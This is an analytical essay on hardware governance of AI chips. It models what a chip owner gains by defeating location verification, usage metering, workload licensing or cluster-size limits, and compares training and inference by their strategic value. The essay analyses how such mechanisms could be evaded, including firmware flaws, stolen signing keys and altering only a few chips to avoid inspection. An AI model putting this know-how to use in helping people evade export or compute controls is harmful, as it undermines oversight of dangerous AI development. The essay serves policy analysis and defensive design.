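# What an attacker gains by defeating different governance functions on AI chips

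## Governance functions on AI chips and who might attack them

Hardware governance of artificial intelligence tries to enforce rules about AI through the chips it runs on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms do. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Researchers have therefore proposed building governance functions into the chips, which would report or restrict what the owner does with them. An owner who dislikes the rule has a reason to defeat the function, and the strength of that reason depends a good deal on which function it is.

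### Chips, keys and attestation

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of a neural network's computation. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the literature usually uses the H100, from the American company NVIDIA, as its example. Computational work is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers.

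No single chip is fast enough to train a leading model. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations (FLOP) per second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to perform that many, and 100,000 would take about a month. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers use. In the standard training method, each chip handles a share of the model or of the data, and the chips combine their results after every small step rather than only at the end, so training depends on fast links between chips as much as on the chips themselves. Inference (running a finished model) is easier to divide among chips, because one user's request does not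 have to wait for another's.

Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads when it powers up and that controls how the rest of the chip behaves. A signing key is a secret number stored on the chip, which the chip uses to digitally sign messages. Anyone can check a signature against the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce one. The root of trust is the protected part of the chip that holds the key and checks the firmware. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes how the manufacturer embeds the key and how, when the chip starts up, a boot process built around the root of trust checks the firmware and generates a report. Such a report is an attestation, which is a signed statement about a chip's identity, firmware or activity.

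According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, NVIDIA already fuses keys onto the H100 at manufacture, the start-up process verifies that the firmware carries a valid signature, and a separate processor can verify the chip's attestations. A remote regulator who receives an attestation learns that a device holding a certain key and running certain firmware made a certain statement. This is very useful while the key stays secret, but anyone who obtained a copy could sign any statement from any computer, and the signature would still be valid. People other than the chip's owner also have an opportunity to attack it. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties with access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

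### Four functions

Location verification lets an outside party check roughly where a chip is. In the leading approach, servers at known locations time the chip's signed replies. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. The main proposed use is to enforce US export controls on advanced chips, especially on sales to China.

Usage metering counts the work a chip does and reports the count in a form that is hard to falsify. A regulator could add up the counts from many chips to test a developer's claim that a model stayed under a legal threshold, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP. Regulators currently rely on the developer's own figure, and Ansari found no independent technical check in the EU, the US or the UK.

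Workload licensing lets a chip run only with a valid digital permit, which a manufacturer or regulator issues and has to renew. The permit may cover all work up to some allowance, or only approved kinds of work.

A cluster-size limit restricts how many chips can exchange data fast enough to work as one machine. Chips inside an authorised group, called a pod, communicate at full speed, but traffic leaving the pod has to use slow links. The limit is meant to block large training runs that need thousands of chips working in sync, without affecting small jobs.

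### How a report becomes a restriction

Location verification and usage metering only report where a chip is and how much it is used, so an attacker defeats them by getting someone to believe a false report. A chip that fails a location check keeps computing as before. Licensing and cluster limits instead stop forbidden work from running, or make it too slow to be useful, so an attacker has to get the hardware to do what its designers tried to prevent.

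A reporting function becomes an enforcement function once a rule acts on the report. Sometimes that rule sits inside the chip's own packaging. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world. Its basic role is to verify claims that the owner wants or has to prove, but its firmware can optionally enforce rules as well. The same location check can therefore produce a report under one configuration and, under another, stop any chip that fails to show it is near a trusted landmark. Similarly, a meter becomes part of a licence if the chip stops when the count reaches an allowance.

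The rule can also sit wholly outside the chip, as a current example from NVIDIA shows. In December 2025 Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported on a new, optional service for tracking data-centre GPUs, which NVIDIA said had no "kill switch". On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025. The tool is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. Earlier that month the US Commerce Department had begun to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive who has customers in Malaysia that would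 gladly promise to install the tool if that helped them get approved.

Location reporting could be enforced without a kill switch, since a customer who cannot produce a satisfactory report may find it harder to buy more chips. This is a weaker restriction than a licence built into the hardware, because it affects only future purchases and the customer's existing chips keep running.

### The owner as attacker

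The person who gains from faking an AI chip's location or running an unlicensed workload on it is usually the chip's owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. The owner also has the chip in private for as long as an attack takes. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, therefore uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including a company that merely wants to evade a regulation.

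Chipmakers designed today's security features for cloud providers, not for governance. These providers rent the same hardware to many customers and want to assure each of them that nobody else can read their data or models. They usually do this with a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that shields code and data from the other software on the machine. Its designers mostly expect attacks to come through software. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current versions are not secure against physical attack, so their users have to trust whoever can physically reach the hardware. Ansari quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Cloud customers can reasonably accept this risk, since a provider caught prying into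 their chips would lose business. A regulator, however, would have to trust the same party that the governance function is meant to constrain.

How much this matters depends on the setting, which CNAS classes as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. The examples below are illustrations based on the ordinary meaning of those terms.

A domestic cloud company that must report its usage to a regulator is in a minimally adversarial context. Cheating would save it some trouble or fees, but it has to worry about courts, auditors and its reputation. It might exploit a badly configured setting, but it is unlikely to take chips apart.

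In a covertly adversarial context, the owner would cheat if it expected not to get caught. An example is a state that has signed a treaty limiting large training runs and admits inspectors, but secretly falsifies the meters in one building. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its description of this attacker from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who hold that cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. The post adds that a covert attacker has to stay hidden on every attempt, whereas an open one can try as often as it likes. Altering more chips also raises a covert attacker's risk of exposure. If inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of exposing any given altered chip, independently of the others, a cheat who alters 10 chips escapes notice about 90 per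 cent of the time, and one who alters 500 does so less than 1 per cent of the time.

An openly adversarial owner does not care whether its tampering is discovered. An organisation that runs smuggled chips in a country where the exporting state has no inspectors or courts has already broken the export rules, so evidence of tampering does it little further harm. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports one such case, along with NVIDIA's reply that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket". The same chip can also pass through two contexts, because the middleman who diverts it has to stay hidden from US authorities while the final user may not need to.

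The contexts describe how much an attacker minds exposure. Ansari instead sorts attackers by what they can do. Commercial actors mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-resourced non-state groups can mount selective physical attacks. States with specialised laboratories can alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for them to alter thousands one at a time. Ansari sees a graver danger in a compromised supply chain, which could spread a weakness across a whole production run. A state's ability doesn't determine how much it minds exposure, since the same state can be covert under a treaty and open about chips it has smuggled. CNAS suggests that chips which merely show evidence of tampering could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible. If the owner is openly adversarial, no inspector will see that evidence, so the function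 itself has to withstand the attack.

### What exists in late 2026

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has functional prototypes or production systems, and a "near-term" one still needs engineering but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is a concept without a clear route to a product. Where his sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

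| Function | Effect | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Reports | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Usage metering | Reports | Requires R&D |
| Workload licensing | Restricts | Requires R&D when the hardware enforces it |
| Cluster-size limit | Restricts | Speculative on the chip; near-term through outside infrastructure |

Location verification has advanced since April, and NVIDIA's tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, roughly as many as a single frontier developer might use for one training run. But its users so far have mostly been customers who have an interest in showing where their chips are, so its adoption is weak evidence about owners who want to deceive. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that a system based on timed signals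 is feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and would give investigators leads. It also concludes that the system's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

US law may soon require checks on the location of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, which would mandate them, was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill in mid-November 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. They never put this in writing. The bill also leaves room for milder methods than signals from the chip,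 such as facility inspections and company attestations, so feasibility depends on which method the final rules require.

Metering could use counters already on the H100, which track FLOP, memory accesses and traffic between chips. These counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest of the metering designs against a hostile owner because firmware can access them. Nobody has shown a working prototype of a purpose-built meter.

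Intel already uses licensing commercially, selling processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. This shows that the business model works, but a customer trying to avoid a fee is a fairly mild adversary. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on future AI chips, with each block checking for authorisation. The paper also describes a firmware version as quicker to deploy but possibly vulnerable to sophisticated physical attack. CNAS had earlier proposed firmware updates of this kind as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion.

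Cluster-size limits are the furthest from use. Fast links within a group of chips (a pod) are standard, but no chip yet enforces a slower speed for communication outside an authorised pod. The right speed is also unknown. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari, citing the same report, allows a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. On these estimates, if work began at the end of 2026, secure chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Faster chip design would shorten the first stage, but the second depends on how quickly data centres replace their existing chips.

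## How to compare the gains from different attacks

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an engineering study of the guarantee processor, proposes that getting round a governance function should cost more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. By this standard, the function does not have to withstand every possible attack. Ansari proposes a similar test for commercial and non-state attackers, who should find cheating more expensive than complying. Applying the test to several functions requires expressing costs and benefits in the same units. The formulas below are one simple way to do this, assembled from the economics of crime and of computer security rather than taken from the literature on AI chips.

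### The gain from a break

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. What counts is therefore the difference from the next best option, and not the whole of the loot. An owner who breaks a governance function likewise gives up whatever the chips were doing before, so the gain from the break is

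G = (yearly value of the chips' best use after the break − yearly value of their best use before it) × years until discovery

Subtracting what a chip could already earn matters because most governed chips still have some permitted use. If a chip earns $1.50 an hour on permitted work and would earn $2 on forbidden work, defeating the governance function gains its owner 50 cents an hour. If the function had locked the chip completely, the gain would be the full $2.

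The best use before the break also includes other ways to do the forbidden work. Suppose a forbidden job is worth $10 per chip-hour to an owner who could rent unrestricted chips elsewhere for $3. Without a break, the owner clears $7 on the rented chips while its own chips earn $2 on permitted work, for a total of $9. After a break, its own chips do the forbidden job and the total is $10. The gain is therefore $1, rather than the $8 it would be if the owner couldn't rent chips elsewhere. A black market or a lax cloud company reduces the gain from breaking the function, but only by letting the owner do the forbidden work without breaking it.

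An attacker's gain usually ends when the attack is discovered, because the authorities seize the chips or the manufacturer repairs the flaw. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) modelled thieves who use one undisclosed software flaw to rob company after company. In their model, the flaw is worth the expected profit from a single theft divided by the chance that a theft reveals the flaw. Doubling that chance halves the flaw's value, even if the police never catch a thief. The same arithmetic applies to an altered chip that inspectors might discover. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent each month, the attack lasts 20 months on average, and if it is 10 per cent, the attack lasts 10 months.

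### An owner with 10,000 chips

One numerical example will serve for all four functions, and all of its figures are assumptions. An owner has 10,000 AI chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The chips average 40 per cent of that speed, and an hour of one chip's work is worth $2. Over a year of 8,760 hours, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, this comes to:

- 10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 = about $175 million
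- 10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP

This is a large cluster, but not one of the largest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that Meta trained the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, also from 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. Frontier developers now use at least ten times as many chips as the owner in the example. Still, the owner's cluster would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, using about $14 million worth of chip time.

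The $2 an hour is an assumed market rent. Actual rents vary with the chip, the contract and the year, and a rent of $4 would double every dollar figure based on it. The purchase price gives a rough check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100, which would make the whole cluster worth $300 million. At $2 an hour, the chips would earn that back in just under 21 months, before electricity and staff. Those running costs mostly don't affect the gain, because the owner pays them both before and after the break. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, however, the running costs are an added expense and the gain is smaller than the rent.

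### What an attack costs

The direct cost of an attack is F + n·c, where F is the one-off cost of developing the attack, n is the number of devices the attacker has to alter, and c is the cost of altering each one. An attacker may spend a great deal on finding a firmware flaw and then almost nothing per chip, whereas one who tampers with the hardware has to start again on every chip. This is why Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry that flaws in software or firmware could let a state compromise large numbers of chips very quickly.

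The cost per device has to include the failures. If each attempt costs a, a share s of attempts succeed, and every failure destroys a chip worth K, then the cost of one successfully altered chip is

c = (a + (1 − s)·K) / s

Suppose an attempt costs $1,000, and half of all attempts succeed while the other half destroy a $30,000 chip. Each success then costs $2,000 in attempts plus one destroyed chip, or $32,000. A chip designer can therefore raise c substantially by making tampering more likely to destroy the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends doing this by placing the security circuits right beside the circuits that do the chip's ordinary work.

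The off-switch design also shows how repeating a security block many times on each chip can raise c. Its main adversary is a clandestine project with $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, which leaves at most $100,000 per chip. If each chip contains 10,000 security blocks and the attacker has to disable most of them, the budget allows at most $20 per block, even if the project got its chips for nothing. This calculation assumes that the attacker has to disable the blocks one by one. A thief who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited valid licences, and n would fall to one. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit what a single theft could unlock.

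F is a less dependable deterrent than c, because attackers can share it. Schechter and Smith warn that a company can still be at risk even if finding a flaw would cost a thief more than the company has to steal, because the thief can steal from every organisation that uses the same system. The same applies to chips of the same model. If a method costs $50 million to develop, an owner who would gain $20 million from it would lose money by developing it alone, but five such owners could each pay $10 million and make a net gain of $10 million.

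An attacker who might get caught also faces an expected penalty of p·L, where L is the resulting loss, such as fines, confiscated chips and lost access to new ones, and p is how much the attack raises the chance of that loss. In the example, confiscation alone would cost $300 million, so a 20 per cent chance of it adds $60 million to the expected cost of the attack. Because p includes only this increase, p·L is close to zero for an openly adversarial owner, and only F + n·c deters the attack.

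A covert attacker's chance of being caught, p, grows with the number of compromised devices, n, even if inspectors check very few. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors closely examine one in every thousand finished devices before delivery, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching an attacker who had compromised 1,000. Compromising more devices also requires more people, any of whom may talk. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part, as one of the larger known deceptions of this kind. The paper predicts that a company facing random inspections would limit any easily detectable tampering to a few devices, which it could plausibly report as lost.

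A covert attacker may therefore do best to alter only some of its chips. Schechter and Smith reach a similar conclusion about thieves who attack many targets at once, since each additional target puts the loot from all the others at risk. Suppose that every altered chip yields the same gain, that each has a 1 per cent chance of exposure, and that the attacker loses everything if inspectors find any of them. The expected gain from altering n chips is then proportional to n × 0.99^n, which peaks at about 100 chips, so an attacker with 10,000 chips would do best to alter only about 1 per cent of them.

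### The minimum cost per device

Putting the pieces together, an attack pays if

G > F + n·c + p·L

Solving for c gives the minimum cost per device that deters the attack:

c* = (G − F − p·L) / n

A rational attacker who cares only about expected value will not alter a device if doing so costs at least c*. When F + p·L exceeds G, c* is negative, and the function needs no physical protection against that attacker.

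The table applies the formula to a break that gains the owner the full $175 million over one year. The open attacker already has a working method and does not mind exposure. The covert attacker must spend $25 million developing a method and faces an expected penalty of $60 million, which the table holds fixed for simplicity.

| Devices the attacker must alter | Minimum cost per device, open attacker | Minimum cost per device, covert attacker |
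|---|---|---|
| 1 | $175 million | $90 million |
| 100 | $1.75 million | $900,000 |
| 10,000 | $17,500 | $9,000 |

The gain is the same in every row of the table. A chip that costs $20,000 to alter is secure enough if the attacker has to alter all 10,000 chips, but far from secure if altering one is enough. Nobody is likely to build a $30,000 chip that costs $175 million to alter. If a single device can make a function fail, its designers would do better to limit what one false device can achieve, or to make sure that somebody notices it quickly.

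Such large differences in n are realistic. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract sensitive data, but might have to modify thousands or millions to get round licensing restrictions. Aarne and Petrie expect that breaking rules on AI development would take many compromised chips, while even a few would allow some violations of rules on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or deployment.

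The number of devices doesn't matter in this way when the gain is proportional to it. If each altered chip earns its owner a separate $17,500, an open attacker with a ready-made method will pay up to $17,500 per chip, whether it has ten chips or ten thousand. The dangerous case is a large gain that depends on a few devices. The defender also has to run the calculation for the cheapest attack available, because a high c on every chip offers little protection if an attacker can get the same result with a stolen key.

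### Private gain and harm to others

G measures only what the attacker gains from the break. Becker separates the gain to offenders from the harm to everyone else, and defines the net damage to society as the harm minus the gain. For AI chips, the two can differ greatly. An owner who avoids paying a licence fee on 10,000 chips might gain tens of millions of dollars, while the licensor loses about the same amount and nobody else is much affected. A group that used the same chips for 29 days to train a model for designing biological weapons would use about $14 million of chip time. It might earn nothing from the model, but the harm could be many billions of dollars. Ranking these attacks by the market value of the computing would put them in the wrong order.

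Market value can also understate the attacker's gain. An ordinary customer would pay $2 for an hour, but a government that expected a military advantage might value the same hour at far more. O'Gara and colleagues argue that anti-tampering measures may need to be unusually reliable because covert evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages. In the formula, a higher value per hour raises G and c* in proportion.

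A defender has to consider both the private gain, which determines how expensive an attack must be to deter the owner, and the harm, which determines how much it is worth spending on protection. Suppose better protection adds $500 to the price of each chip, or $5 million for the cluster. If a successful attack would do $1 billion of harm, the protection is worth buying if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than half a percentage point. If the harm would be only $10 million, it would have to lower the chance by more than 50 percentage points. Becker takes seriously the question of how many offences society should permit, and a regulator might reasonably tolerate some cheating on a function whose failure harms hardly anyone.

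When the attacker is a state, gain and harm are harder to separate. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to restrict AI development. Each power values continued cooperation at 1, victory in an unrestricted race at U, and either defeat or a catastrophe at 0. Let D be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and W the probability that the power that cheats first will win if it does not. Cheating then pays when

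U × (1 − D) × W > 1

With U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, a state will cheat only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on U, the value states place on victory. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

In this model, some of the public harm falls on the attacker, so a state that fears a catastrophe gains less from cheating. Fast detection also reduces the gain, because it gives the other side time to respond and keeps W near one half. Aarne and Petrie also note that a state could gain more by breaking an enforced rule than a monitored one, since its rivals' chips would still be bound by the rule. The gain can therefore depend on how well the function works on everyone else's chips. They acknowledge that the model probably understates the temptation to cheat in some cases, because it assumes that defeat by a rival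 is as bad as a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

### How the balance changes over time

So far the value of a forbidden use and the number of chips it requires have stayed fixed. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models what happens as an AI capability gets cheaper. Each actor in the model compares the capability's value with the cost of acquiring it. After someone demonstrates the capability at the frontier, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then have a private reason to want it, including some that the authorities do not trust. As the gap between this demand and the access the authorities will tolerate keeps widening, enforcement may eventually require more than they can sustain, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

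Sytsma does not treat failure as inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can influence most of them. Measures that make a capability harder to acquire, such as export controls and rules on cloud access, mainly affect actors for whom it was barely worth acquiring. These measures give governments a limited amount of time, which Sytsma recommends extending through enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors to monitor rises. Governments should use that time to develop defences aimed at the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm, which for a biological weapon would presumably include laboratory materials. Such defences reduce the harm from a broken governance function without making the function harder to break.

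This stylised framework about how many actors want a capability does not settle which governance function needs the strongest protection, because that depends on how many devices each attack requires and what the attacker gains, which vary by function. The framework is relevant to how long a given level of protection will last, because breaking a governance function is one way of acquiring a capability. If other ways of acquiring it get cheaper, the attacker gains less from a break, as with the owner who could rent chips elsewhere. But more efficient algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a capability requires, which makes the attack cheaper.

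Suppose the required number of chips halves every year and altering each chip costs $10,000. A capability that takes 10,000 altered chips today, at a cost of $100 million, would take only 1,250 in three years, at a cost of $12.5 million. If the capability is still worth as much to the attacker, c* doubles every year. The manufacturer largely fixes the actual cost of physical tampering when it makes the chip, which may stay in use for years. A designer who wants the protection to last should therefore aim for the c* of the chip's final year in service, which after three years is eight times the initial c*.

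## Which uses of AI chips have the greatest strategic value

A use of AI chips has high strategic value when it greatly changes what a state or company can do compared with its rivals. Searching for weaknesses in a rival's power grid has more strategic value than training a shopping assistant, even though an hour on the chip rents for the same price.

### What each use needs from the hardware

In pretraining, a new model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that store what it has learned. Post-training makes the model more useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. Researchers also run experiments to test ideas before committing to an expensive run. Running the finished model is called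 inference, which includes answering questions and working as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. Military and surveillance uses of existing models are also inference, but even a small amount of such use can matter a great deal.

The table compares these uses by rough orders of magnitude. Estimates of actual training runs support the pretraining figures, and most of the other figures are inferred from how the work divides among chips.

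| Use | Chips needed | Fast links needed | Duration | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | 100,000 or more | Across the whole run | Months | No, once someone has copied the weights |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Hundreds to 100,000 or more | Among the chips that update the weights | Days to months | No, for the same reason |
| Research experiments | One to tens of thousands each | Within each experiment | Hours to weeks | No, researchers keep what they learned |
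| Inference, including teams of agents | Tens per copy of a large model, up to millions in all | Within each copy | Continuous | It can stop at once, but finished work remains |
| Military or surveillance use | Often hundreds or thousands | Within each copy | Continuous | It can stop at once, but the harm to people remains |

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The owner with 10,000 chips would need about four years to complete it. GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Finishing Grok 4's in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of that growth would raise the requirement to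 more than 700,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

Developers have also been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks this trend could end after 2027. Developers might then use more chips or spread each run over more clusters. Spreading runs would be easier with low-communication training, in which distant groups of chips rarely exchange data.

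Pretraining produces a file of model weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after it has finished, the owner can keep a copy of the model and still use it elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning depends less than pretraining on one tightly connected cluster, because the chips spend much of their time running inference to generate attempts. Separate groups of chips can do this and send their results to the chips that update the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's top speed, and reinforcement learning at most 20 per cent. A FLOP count therefore tends to understate how much chip time reinforcement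 learning uses. An owner can also skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

Experiments need fast links only within each run, but a run can be large. Lee calculates that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, so a leading laboratory can now run experiments as large as the training runs for the frontier models of 2023. Most experiments are much smaller. The owner in the example could use a year's computing to run about 126 experiments, each using 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

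For inference, the main constraint is often memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, connected by fast links. Separate copies of the model don't need fast links to each other, and agents working as a team mostly exchange text, which an ordinary network can carry. Suppose 20 chips can serve 100 agents at once. The owner's 10,000 chips could then run 50,000 agents, and 1,000 chips could still run 5,000, even though they would take 40 years to train Grok 4.

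There are few public figures on how many chips military and surveillance uses require, but a rough estimate is possible for one case. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If a government wanted a model with 100 billion weights to read 1,000 words a day from each of 100 million people, the model would have to process about 1.3 × 10^11 tokens a day, which takes 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That would require 750 chips at the speed assumed in the example, or 3,000 at a quarter of that speed. A country that could never train a frontier model might easily acquire that many.

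Some military uses, such as drones that carry their own small processors, do not involve data-centre chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor inside a military system could verify claims about how its makers had configured it, but they consider it very difficult to prevent anyone from swapping out the chip in a conflict.

### How developers divide their chips

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI together had about 6.1 million. These are median estimates with wide margins, and DeepMind's share could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

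OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D took the larger share. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025, so inference took about 40 per cent. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was nearly $10 billion, more than in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

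The final training run, which produces the released model, takes up a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate its share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. If OpenAI's share was still about a tenth in 2025, final training runs took about 5 per cent of all its computing. The final runs' share of FLOP was probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

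The step with the smallest share can still be essential to the process, so these proportions don't settle which use matters most. There are three main positions on the question.

### The largest training run

Legal thresholds such as the EU's are based on the computing used to train a single model, which makes sense if the largest training run matters most. The best argument that it does is that every later use depends on the trained model. A more capable model improves the work of every chip that runs it, while running more copies of a model may not help with a task beyond its ability. Very large runs are also hard to hide, and few organisations can afford them, so regulators can watch for them without monitoring everyone else.

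A recent proposal partly fits this position. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks perplexity could help coordinate a slowdown in AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, so an agreement on it would control how fast pretrained models improve. But better algorithms can lower perplexity without a larger training run. A limit on perplexity would cover this progress, which a limit on chips would miss.

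The size of the final training run has already proved an unreliable guide to capability. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the company's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run partly to market pressure, since scaling up post-training would have taken more time, and expected training compute to rise again with the next flagship model. Denain and Wu add that if most of the money goes to exploration, a competitor that learns what works can replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. In that case, a limit on the largest run would hold back the leader more than its followers.

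A direct test would compare models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, while letting the smaller models use more inference compute. If the smaller models still failed at the strategically important tasks, the largest training run would be the bottleneck. If the extra inference closed the gap, a limit on training would protect much less.

### Inference and AI research by agents

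AI research now provides the best argument that inference matters at least as much as training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher's agent use would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

In November OpenAI published the second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures. Median usage in October was $2,400 a day, and agents did an average of 5.7 workdays of work per researcher per day. They completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

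If OpenAI's margin is similar to the 40 per cent that Anthropic earned in 2025, providing $2,400 worth of agents costs it about $1,440. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 30 chips running for a day. Every 30 chips could therefore support one researcher at this level, and 10,000 chips could support about 330. The heaviest users need far more chips, and some spend as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

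This use of inference can also improve the next training run. OpenAI's researchers said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. They had credited humans with the ideas they discussed for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. An attacker who unlocks inference chips may therefore gain better training methods as well as more finished work.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for governance depend on whether the extra inference improves a model's performance after release or becomes part of a more complex training programme inside the laboratory. Ord expects rapid growth in inference after release to make open-weight models somewhat less important. A likely reason is that a downloaded model is of limited use to anyone who can't afford the chips to run it at full strength. Inference inside the laboratory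 blurs the line between running a model and training one, a distinction that some governance rules depend on.

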